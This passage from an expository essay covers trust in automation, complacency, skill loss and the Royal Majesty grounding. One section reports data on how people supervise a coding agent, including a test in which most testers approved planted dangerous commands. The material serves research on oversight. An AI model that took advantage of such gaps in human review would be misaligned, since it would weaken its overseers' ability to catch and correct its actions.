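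The aid's starting reliability made a difference. In a follow-up, 49 people used an aid that was right 70% of the time at first and always right by the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. In the first block, they trusted their aid less than the earlier group had trusted the one that started at 50%, so higher initial trust can't explain the difference. Lee and See had already collected estimates of the reliability below which trust drops quickly, which ranged from 60% to 90% depending on the system. The 70% start falls within that range and the 50% start below it.

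The laboratory's explanation resembles the disuse trap. People who have learned that an aid is no better than guessing may stop comparing its advice with what they see, and without feedback they would not notice it improving. Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure whether participants stopped checking, so this is a conjecture.

The result does not fully fit the disuse trap, because the first group's trust fell without clear disuse. Their answers became more accurate as the aid improved, so they must have followed its advice at least some of the time, even as they trusted it less and less. Their choice of mode also did not hide the evidence, since the recommendation appeared on every trial whether or not they followed it. In Gao and Lee's scheme, this is mode-independent automation with a very poor display.

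Even a very poor display does not explain the last block. Under Gao and Lee's rule, belief always moves towards the true capability, however slowly, so it cannot fall once the aid is perfect. The fall may have continued because participants judged the aid against their own reading of the panels. Someone who judges 70% of the panels correctly, and counts every disagreement as the aid's mistake, will rate a perfect aid as 70% accurate. If so, more trials of the same kind would not have helped, but telling participants the right answers might have.

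### Sixteen people and a delivery robot

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the hospital example, described in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. They recruited 19 people in the United States through an online platform, paid each $12 for about an hour, and excluded three who had not taken the task seriously. The other 16 played a hospital worker who sorts medicines and has robots to deliver them. Each did five practice trials and then 60 more. In every trial, a robot with a new name offered to make a delivery to one room or several, and the participant chose whether to send it alone or steer it. The participant then counted coloured shapes, which stood for the medicines.

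A robot that went alone succeeded in 75% of both simple and complex deliveries. When it failed, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise to do better, or a denial that the mistake was its own. A short explanation might be that it had mixed up the room numbers. A long one added detail and a remedy, for instance that a smudge on the camera had caused the mistake and a staff member had since cleaned the lens.

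Mangalindan and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to estimate trust. They assumed that a participant's trust is either high or low at any moment, and that it can't be observed directly but shows in the choice between sending and steering. An algorithm searched for the probabilities that made the recorded choices most likely. In the fitted model, participants had a 94% probability of starting in the low state. The researchers attributed this partly to failures during practice and partly to the participants' age.

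When trust was high, participants sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones. When trust was low, they still sent it on 51% of simple deliveries and 46% of complex ones. The next table gives the estimated chance that one trial changed their trust.

| What happened in the trial | Low trust became high | High trust became low |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded alone | 21% | 0% |
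| It failed and gave a short explanation | 0% | 17% |
| It failed and gave a long explanation | 10% | 26% |
| It failed, apologised and promised to improve | 4% | 33% |
| It failed and denied the mistake | 0% | 12% |
| The participant steered | 0% | 86% |

In the bottom row, which matters most for the disuse trap, low trust never became high after a manual delivery. One would expect this if steering the robot gives no evidence of how it drives alone.

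Distrustful participants regained trust mainly after the robot completed a delivery autonomously. On simple deliveries, this required the participant to send the robot (probability 0.51), the robot to succeed (0.75), and the success to restore trust (0.21). The chance of regaining trust was therefore about 8% per trial, and the average wait was about 12 trials, a fifth of the experiment. On complex deliveries, the average wait was about 14 trials. Long explanations and apologies after failures sometimes restored trust too, but they contributed much less. Even if the robot had given a long explanation after every failure, the chance on simple deliveries would have risen only from 8% to a little over 9%.

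Low trust in this experiment was thus persistent but not an absorbing state. With an 8% chance of leaving it on each trial, nearly a fifth of people who start with low trust would still be there after 20 trials, but fewer than one in a hundred would stay there for all 60. Many of those who left would later return. If the four messages were equally common, the same estimates imply that people who met only simple deliveries would spend about 40% of the time in the low state in the long run, while people who met only complex ones would spend over 60%. The main reason for the difference is that people with high trust occasionally steered the robot on complex deliveries, and steering was far more likely to end high trust than a robot failure was.

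Mangalindan and colleagues read that last estimate as a sign that participants found manual control unpleasant, or that taking over made them revise their trust downwards. But they inferred trust from participants' choices, so the estimate calls for some caution. When a participant steers several times in a row, the algorithm's estimate of their trust will drop, whatever they actually felt. The same problem affects, to a lesser degree, the finding that low trust never rose after a manual delivery. As a check, participants also rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial, and the model's estimates rose and fell with these ratings. However, the researchers compared averages over groups of three trials, so the check can't confirm what happened after any single delivery.

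### How much depends on trying the robot anyway

The escape rate depends far more on participants' willingness to send a robot they distrust than on the robot's ability. If the robots had succeeded 99% of the time and nothing else had changed, the average wait on simple deliveries would have fallen only from about 12 trials to 9. If distrustful participants had sent the robot on one delivery in ten instead of one in two, the wait would have grown to about 63 trials, longer than the experiment. If they had never sent it, only evidence from elsewhere could have ended their distrust.

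The 51% describes the group as a whole, because Mangalindan and colleagues pooled the data and estimated one set of probabilities for all sixteen participants. The figure would look much the same whether each participant, when distrustful, sent the robot about half the time, or some nearly always sent it and others hardly ever did. For those who hardly ever sent it, the average wait of 12 trials would be badly wrong. The pooled figure could therefore hide a few people in a real disuse trap.

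Participants could also get past a bad opinion of the robot more easily than workers in most jobs could. Sending the robot took one click and saved the effort of steering, and a failed delivery harmed no patient. A real worker with low trust might send the robot far less than half the time. But real workers also have months to change their minds. Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that research on trust in teams assumes trust converges over time, but the studies typically last only hours or days. They modelled the possibility that small disturbances lead to different endpoints over longer periods.

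### When steering was the better choice

Refusing to send the robot could be a sound choice. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and any delivery by hand earned 30. With robots that succeeded three times in four, sending one earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, compared with 30 for steering it by hand. Participants who sought only the highest score, as instructed, should have steered all 60 deliveries.

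By Dzindolet and colleagues' benchmark, low reliance in this experiment is not necessarily disuse, and participants with high trust, who sent the robot on every simple delivery, gave up 17.5 points each time. They may have done so because their pay didn't depend on their score and steering took time and attention. But nobody measured whether effort mattered enough to make sending the robot worthwhile, so the data don't show whether a participant who relied on it less was being cautious or wrongly distrusted a useful robot.

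Sending the robot and steering it would have earned the same on average if the robot had succeeded on about 87% of its deliveries. At a 95% success rate, sending it would have earned an average of 42.5 points, and a distrustful participant would have earned 12.5 fewer points on each delivery they steered. Lasting low trust under those conditions would have been much better evidence of a disuse trap.

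## How high trust lets failures go unnoticed

In Mangalindan and colleagues' delivery experiment, participants with high trust sent the robot on every simple delivery, although it failed one time in four. They knew about each failure because the robot explained it, apologised for it or denied responsibility. But many real failures produce no alert. If a robot takes a blood sample to the wrong ward, for example, the operator finds out only by checking.

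High-trust lock-in depends on silent failures, so it is not simply the reverse of the disuse trap. The robot drives alone all day and produces plenty of evidence, but the operator doesn't notice the failures.

### What an inattentive operator sees

Let r be the robot's true success rate and d the chance that the operator notices a failure. Suppose the operator counts every delivery as a success unless they notice that it failed. Their count then includes the real successes, a share r of all deliveries, and the failures they missed, a share (1 − r)(1 − d). Adding the two gives the perceived reliability:

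perceived reliability = r + (1 − r)(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − r)d

An operator who notices every failure (d = 1) sees the robot's true success rate, but if the operator notices none (d = 0), the robot appears perfect no matter how often it fails.

Now suppose d depends on trust. The operator watches every delivery closely while trust is below 0.8, so d is 1, but only glances at the screen once trust is higher, so d is 0.2. Trust moves gradually towards perceived reliability, and the robot succeeds 70% of the time. If trust starts below 0.8, the operator sees a success rate of 0.70, and trust settles there. If it starts above 0.8, the operator sees a success rate of 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, and trust settles there instead. Out of 100 deliveries, 30 fail, and the inattentive operator notices six and counts the other 24 as successes.

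Unlike the minimal model, this one is bistable. If trust drops from 0.94 to 0.90, it climbs back, because the operator still isn't watching closely and still sees a success rate of 94%.

Suppose an operator would complete 75% of the deliveries by hand. Autonomy is then worth using only if the robot's success rate is above 0.75, so the operator takes over when their trust falls below that threshold. An operator whose trust is heading for 0.70 correctly takes the joystick. An operator whose trust is at 0.94 leaves the robot running, which is misuse. This misuse sustains itself because high trust makes the operator miss failures, and missing them keeps trust high.

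Luck can decide whether an operator takes over or stops watching closely. Suppose the operator's trust starts at 0.78, then moves a twentieth of the way to 1 after each apparent success and a twentieth of the way to 0 after each noticed failure. If the first delivery fails, which has a 30% chance, trust drops to 0.741 and the operator takes over. If the first two succeed, which has a 49% chance, trust passes 0.8 and the operator stops watching closely.

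From then on, any change in the robot's true success rate shifts the perceived rate by only d times as much. If a robot that used to succeed 95% of the time drops to 70%, the inattentive operator sees a fall from 99% to 94%. Even a robot that succeeded only 10% of the time would look 82% reliable. In practice the operator would find out about a robot that bad, because nurses would ring to ask where their samples were. Such complaints raise d without any effort from the operator, so high-trust lock-in is most likely where failures cause harm late, or harm people who have no reason to call.

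The operator is locked in more firmly when trust changes slowly. With the minimal model's step of one-fifth, a single noticed failure lowers trust from 0.94 to 0.752, and the operator starts watching again. With a step of one-twentieth, the operator starts watching again only after four noticed failures in a row, or a slightly longer cluster. At d = 0.2, the operator notices a failure only about once every 17 deliveries.

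A high enough d would remove the problem. For this robot, the upper resting point exists only if 0.3 × d is less than 0.2, that is, if d is below two-thirds. At d = 0.5, trust would still settle at 0.85. At d = 0.7, it would fall toward 0.79, and on the way the operator would start watching closely and discover the other failures.

### How much people miss

The best-known evidence that people can miss this much comes from a laboratory flight task. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers three jobs at once. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand and watched for engine faults missed by the software that monitored the gauges. The software caught the same share of faults throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant software detected about 33% of the faults it missed, compared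 with about 82% for those with the variable software. When monitoring the gauges was the only job, people detected faults very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference.

If people noticed 33% of the 70% robot's failures (d = 0.33), its perceived reliability would be 0.90, enough to sustain high trust. If they noticed 82% (d = 0.82), it would be 0.75, which is too low. The experiment shows that busy people working with automation whose reliability is constant can miss enough failures for the trust lock-in to hold. But Parasuraman and colleagues varied the pattern of reliability and the workload, so the result doesn't establish that trust lowered detection.

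In two experiments with a simulated process plant, published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. This agrees with Lee's finding that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance, so operators were evidently ready to revise their opinion when they saw something wrong.

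A correlation like this can arise because trust leads people to watch less, or because watching less means they see fewer faults and so trust more. The loop requires both effects, and the correlation can't show how strong either one is.

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates to test another of Muir and Moray's findings, that trust begins as faith in the machine and only later rests on its dependability and predictability. They did not find that order. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, the entry for the original study in a public atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed, but this failure does not change the evidence linking trust to monitoring.

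In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined such results into a model with two feedback loops. Reliable automation, a heavy workload and a person's disposition all lead the person to pay less attention to the automation. As long as nothing bad seems to follow, the person learns that checking is unnecessary and checks even less, which Parasuraman and Manzey compare to "learned carelessness". If the person notices a failure, especially one with consequences, trust falls and attention returns. In the example, the first loop keeps the operator at 0.94 until they notice a failure and the second loop begins.

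The second loop has the stronger effect each time it operates. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an automation failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. This should make high-trust lock-in fragile, but failures have this larger effect only when people notice them.

Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants could check each diagnosis by clicking on the relevant tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each reading appeared for only ten seconds, so the researchers could record exactly which checks people made. The researchers also describe two earlier studies with this system, in which the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. In one study, 21% of participants followed it, and in the other,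 75% did. Most of those who followed it had not checked every reading they needed. People who had never seen the aid fail in training tended to skip more checks.

A few people checked everything and still followed the wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues therefore distinguish failing to look from looking at contradictory information without taking it in, and from taking it in but dismissing it. This makes d the product of three probabilities. If an operator looks at half the failures, takes in four-fifths of what they look at, and believes the evidence over the machine half the time, d is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Making this operator look at every failure would raise d only to 0.4.

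### The Royal Majesty

All three errors appear in the grounding of the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), gives a detailed account.

The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which works out a position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the bridge's main console. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark, so the autopilot kept steering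 by the false positions. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest. It ran aground near Nantucket at 10:25 the next evening, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. The error had gone unnoticed for about 34 hours, ten hours longer than Lee and See's summary states. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

The master required the officers to plot their position on a paper chart every hour. They did, but they used coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the electronic map. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS was on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed. Neither check could have revealed the error, however careful the officers were, so d was zero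 for both.

Other checks would have revealed the problem. The ship had a receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of GPS, and after the grounding it showed the correct position. Two officers testified that they had compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately. The third regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, but a backup is little use to someone who doesn't know about the failure. The depth alarm stayed silent because it was on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3. On the right setting, it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

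The officers read coordinates off the GPS screen every hour without noticing the letters beside them, although they knew what the letters meant. On the evening of the accident, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, and he didn't think he needed to because the map showed the ship on course.

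The second officer dismissed signs that the ship was off course. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The master came to the bridge several times, but he judged the ship's progress by the same map and chart.

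The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, flaws in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. It suggested that after three and a half years of reliable service, the officers may have believed they no longer needed a second source of position data. That fits the loop well, although investigators had to infer the officers' trust from later testimony. It also fits another explanation, that the officers put their attention where experience had taught them it was needed, since the same habits had presumably done no harm on earlier voyages.

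### When it makes sense not to look

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch should check each one only as often as its failures justify. A system that almost never fails needs few checks, so even an ideal observer will miss some failures that happen between them. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often the operator should check the system and then show that the operator checks it less often.

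Suppose checking a delivery takes the hospital worker one minute, and a failure she misses takes ten minutes to fix later. Checking is worthwhile if more than one delivery in ten fails. With a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, each check saves an average of only six seconds of later work, so she is right not to check. With the 70% robot, each check saves an average of three minutes. But if she believes this robot is 94% reliable, she will expect a check to save only 36 seconds and will again decide not to check. That decision is sensible given her belief, but she overestimates the robot because she has not been checking its deliveries.

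The operator could watch just as little and still estimate the robot's success rate correctly. If she knows that she notices only one failure in five and she noticed six in 100 deliveries, she can infer that there were about 30 failures and that the success rate is about 70%. Or she could check one delivery in five at random and count only those, which would also lead her to 70%, though more slowly than if she checked every delivery. Sparse monitoring leads to lock-in when the operator counts deliveries she never looked at as successes.

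This suggests a way to tell sensible monitoring from complacency, since an operator could catch fewer failures in either case. A sensible operator should check the robot more often when a missed failure would be more serious or when her other work eases off, and she should be able to give a fair estimate of how much she has missed. A complacent operator would keep checking at the same rate and would assume the robot was working well because she hadn't noticed any failures.

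The classic experiments don't settle whether people miss failures because they are complacent. People in Parasuraman and colleagues' study monitored well when they had nothing else to do, so they could evidently detect the faults. When they had three tasks, watching the gauges took attention from the other two, so some neglect may have been reasonable. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests this idea by modeling how often operators in a flight simulation should look at an automated task. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient strategy than they could have, which is some evidence of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

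The life-support studies come closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, since each diagnosis had a definite set of readings that would confirm or refute it. Even so, checking every reading every time is a standard of thoroughness and may not be the best use of a participant's time. If the aid has been right for hours and two other tasks are waiting, a participant may reasonably skip a reading. The Royal Majesty's officers had a much weaker excuse. Glancing at the Loran-C while plotting the hourly position would have taken little time or effort, and a ship that approaches shoals in the wrong place can run aground.

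### Supervising a coding agent

The same question now arises on a large scale with AI agents that write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for them. When Anthropic collected the data in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval before each action. Users could choose to have all actions approved automatically, and they could interrupt the agent at any point.

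People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.) This rise suggests that experienced users hadn't merely stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when needed. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

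The change in supervision is real, but the figures don't show that experienced users are as vigilant as new ones. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people interrupt only in sessions with full auto-approval, and that these have as many turns as other sessions. New users would then interrupt 5 out of every 20 auto-approved turns, or 25%, and experienced users 9 out of every 40, or about 23%. The overall interruption rate would nearly double, even though experienced users interrupted auto-approved turns slightly less often than new users did.

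Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a failure. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions anyway, and that the default settings push new users towards step-by-step approval. Users who reach 750 sessions within a few months presumably liked the tool from the start. Interruption rates don't show how many mistakes Claude made or what share of them users caught, and both are needed to estimate d.

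Results are a possible substitute, since complacent supervisors should get worse ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, people who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. This favours the view that skilled users can safely give the agent more autonomy. But success was judged by evidence such as passing tests or committed work, so work with a fault that no test covers would still count as a success, just as a misdelivered sample does for the inattentive operator.

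Newer data come closer to measuring d. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code (2026)*, published in August, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

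Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review badly, because it published these figures to support replacing user review with an automated check in its product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obvious. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a user who caught 5% of them, the late-session rate, would notice one about every 2,000 commands.

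The decline within a session may not involve trust, though it looks like complacency. Nobody reported how much the testers trusted Claude, and people who have clicked "approve" fifty times may be bored or tired. Real users approve 97% of individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, it is sensible to check plans more closely, because a mistake in a plan affects everything that follows and the user is well placed to spot it. But the poor result on dangerous commands suggests that people give single actions too little attention to catch the rare ones that matter.

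In a test, people who approved actions one at a time missed most of the dangerous ones. Experienced users have changed how they supervise, but we don't yet know whether those who watch instead of approving each action catch more. Researchers could test this by planting the same mistakes in new and experienced users' own projects and comparing how many each group catches.

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In the experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than they blocked themselves. The other 11% would have run without anyone being asked, and a user would learn of them only from their effects.

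## How loss of manual skill holds people to automation

An operator who notices every failure can still end up keeping a poor robot. In the earlier example, the robot completed 70% of its deliveries and the operator would have completed 75% by hand, so a watchful operator would have taken over. Suppose that operator has let the robot drive for a year and now completes only 65% by hand. They still know exactly how often the robot fails, and they are right to leave it running, because their own skill has declined even though the robot hasn't improved.

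*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring a plant may now be inexperienced. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

The operator would still abandon a robot that completed fewer than 65% of its deliveries, so this is not lock-in in the strict sense. But a robot that once had to beat 75% now has to beat only 65%, and that threshold keeps falling as long as the operator's skill does. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who knows their own skill has slipped becomes more inclined to use the robot without trusting it more, but the model doesn't explain how choosing between manual and automatic control changes that skill.

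### Two equations for skill and reliance

Huang and Vishnoi add that link. Their model follows a person who can do each task alone or delegate it to an AI. Let h be the person's skill and a the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of tasks the person delegates. Someone with skill h makes an average error of (1 − h)² on each task, so a skill of 0.5 means an error of 0.25. Skill changes at the rate

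h(1 − h) × [(1 − p)(1 − h) − Δph].

The first term in the square brackets is practice, which improves skill faster when people do more of the tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The second term is decay, which grows with the share of tasks they delegate and with how much skill they have to lose. Δ is the strength of decay relative to practice, and the factor in front of the brackets slows all change near 0 and 1.

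Suppose an employer fixes the share at a quarter. With Δ at 2, Huang and Vishnoi's default, the person's skill settles at 0.6, where practice (0.75 × 0.4) and decay (2 × 0.25 × 0.6) both equal 0.3. A beginner's skill rises to that level and an expert's falls to it. If the employer raises the share to a half, both end up at one third. Any fixed share leads to a single stable skill level, regardless of where the person started.

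A second equation lets the share respond to performance. It changes at the rate

κp(1 − p) × [(1 − h)² − (1 − a)²].

The square brackets now hold the person's error minus the AI's. The person increases delegation while the AI's error is smaller than their own and reduces it while the AI's error is larger, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. Huang and Vishnoi assume that people judge both errors correctly, so the model excludes unnoticed failures.

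Together, the two equations make the model bistable, meaning that it has two stable outcomes. In one, the person's skill approaches 1 and they delegate nothing. In the other, they delegate everything and their skill falls towards 0, which stands for whatever ability remains without practice. The person makes sensible choices throughout, always shifting work towards whichever currently does it better, themselves or the automation.

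### The saddle and the boundary

Between the two outcomes is a point where everything balances. The person is exactly as skilled as the AI, so they have no reason to change how much they delegate, and practice exactly makes up for decay. Setting h equal to a in the skill equation and solving for the share gives

p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa).

With Huang and Vishnoi's default values, an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, the balance point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third.

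Hardly anyone would stay at the point where practice and decay balance. If a person with a skill of 0.5 delegates 36% of the tasks, decay (0.36) outweighs practice (0.32), and they fall slightly behind the AI. They then delegate more, which reduces their practice further. If they delegate 30% instead, practice (0.35) outweighs decay (0.30), so they overtake the AI and start to take tasks back. Whether this person ends up an expert or helpless without the AI therefore depends on a difference of six percentage points in how much they delegate at the start.

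Mathematicians call such a point a saddle. A marble placed in the middle of a horse's saddle rolls back if nudged forwards or backwards, but falls off if nudged sideways. In the model, the combinations of skill and delegation that lead exactly to the balance point form a line. Everyone who starts on one side of this line ends up highly skilled, and everyone who starts on the other side ends up fully reliant. Each side is called a basin, meaning a set of starting points that lead to the same outcome.

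The line slopes upwards, so people can safely delegate more as they become more skilled. With the default values, someone whose skill is 0.2 falls into the low-skill basin if they delegate more than about 7% of their tasks at the outset. In the model, beginners can therefore safely delegate the least, although they have the most to gain from help today. A person with a skill of 0.4 who gives 30% of the tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an average error of 0.327 at first, compared with 0.36 if they worked alone. But that starting point is in the low-skill basin, so their error eventually settles at 0.25, the same as the AI's, while a person who kept practising alone would get close to zero.

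The long-run loss depends on the model's assumption that anyone who practises long enough becomes perfect. If human skill could never reach the AI's level, the AI's error would always be smaller, and full delegation would be the only stable outcome and the one with the fewest errors. The concern therefore applies to tasks where people could surpass the AI with practice, and less to tasks where they no longer can.

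### Better AI and possible remedies

Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI enlarges the low-skill basin. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of one ninth. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates a fifth of their tasks will outgrow the weaker AI but come to rely completely on the stronger one. For any starting point short of the extremes, some AI is good enough to have this effect.

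The harm from relying on a better AI can also take longer to appear. In one of Huang and Vishnoi's examples, the time before the AI user falls behind someone who works alone jumps from about 1.5 to about 4 units of model time when the AI's skill reaches roughly 0.78. Overestimating the AI also enlarges the low-skill basin. The inattentive operator who thought a 70% reliable robot was 94% reliable would therefore be more likely to lose the skill needed to replace it.

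One remedy they analyse is to cut reliance faster, for example at twice the usual rate, whenever the AI does worse than the person. This enlarges the high-skill basin, but it does not help people who start out less skilled than the AI, because they never see it do worse than them on their way to full reliance.

Another remedy is to make delegating less attractive, such as by adding an extra step or setting a target that rewards practice. Reducing the benefit of delegating by 0.11 makes an AI with a skill of 0.5 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.4. The balance point then moves to a skill of 0.4 and a delegation of 43%, which leaves more people on the safe side. However, people then do some tasks by hand that the AI would have done better. Huang and Vishnoi also consider penalising AI-made work when a teacher detects it, which suits a classroom better than a hospital that wants its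 staff to use the robot it bought.

When people adjust their reliance on an AI more slowly, those less skilled than the AI benefit, because they practise for longer and may overtake it before they have handed over most of the work. Those more skilled than the AI are worse off, because they take too long to reclaim their tasks and lose skill in the meantime. A hospital could therefore limit how quickly trainees increase their use of the robot while letting veterans return to the joystick whenever they like.

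Huang and Vishnoi present their model as qualitative and have not calibrated it to human behaviour. They use an invented dataset to show how someone could estimate its parameters. The limits of 7% and one third therefore follow from their default values and do not show how much a real person can delegate. They say it would count against the model if, for instance, early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

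The assumption that people know their own skill is also doubtful. Operators can observe how well they drive only when they drive, so someone who hasn't touched the joystick for a year may still think they are as skilled as they were then. This could slow the shift to full reliance, since they would keep thinking they were better than the robot. It could also lead them to take over in an emergency while overestimating their ability.

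### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, doctors examined patients with or without the AI depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

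The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

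The main weakness is that the before-and-after design had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been examined. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling. The Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating in their reply to several letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

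Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice may not be the reason. The AI was on for only about 53% of the later examinations, so the doctors still did nearly half unaided. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months seems too short for them to forget much. They may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled less when such a system was on. Doctors who carried this habit into unaided examinations would find fewer adenomas, but they could presumably recover quickly.

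A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
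|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish study found a drop because its doctors were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using it entirely.

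The trial is too small to rule out a sizeable loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and they were still learning, which could hide a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same problem. Unaided detection held up after AI was introduced, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve or decline over three years anyway.

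Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tests Huang and Vishnoi's loop, because the doctors didn't choose when to use AI. A decline in their unaided performance could make the AI look better without making them use it more. In their reply, the Polish researchers suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group had lost skill. If the Polish doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations with AI, it would have seemed to add six percentage points, even though they had once done just as well alone. An operator who has lost skill can likewise overestimate a robot's benefit by comparing it with their current manual performance.

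### When the lost skill no longer matters

People often lose skills to machines without harm. Van de Sande and colleagues use the term "skill reallocation" for cases where people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. A doctor using AI to detect polyps, for example, might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel lining. The researchers consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that staff need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

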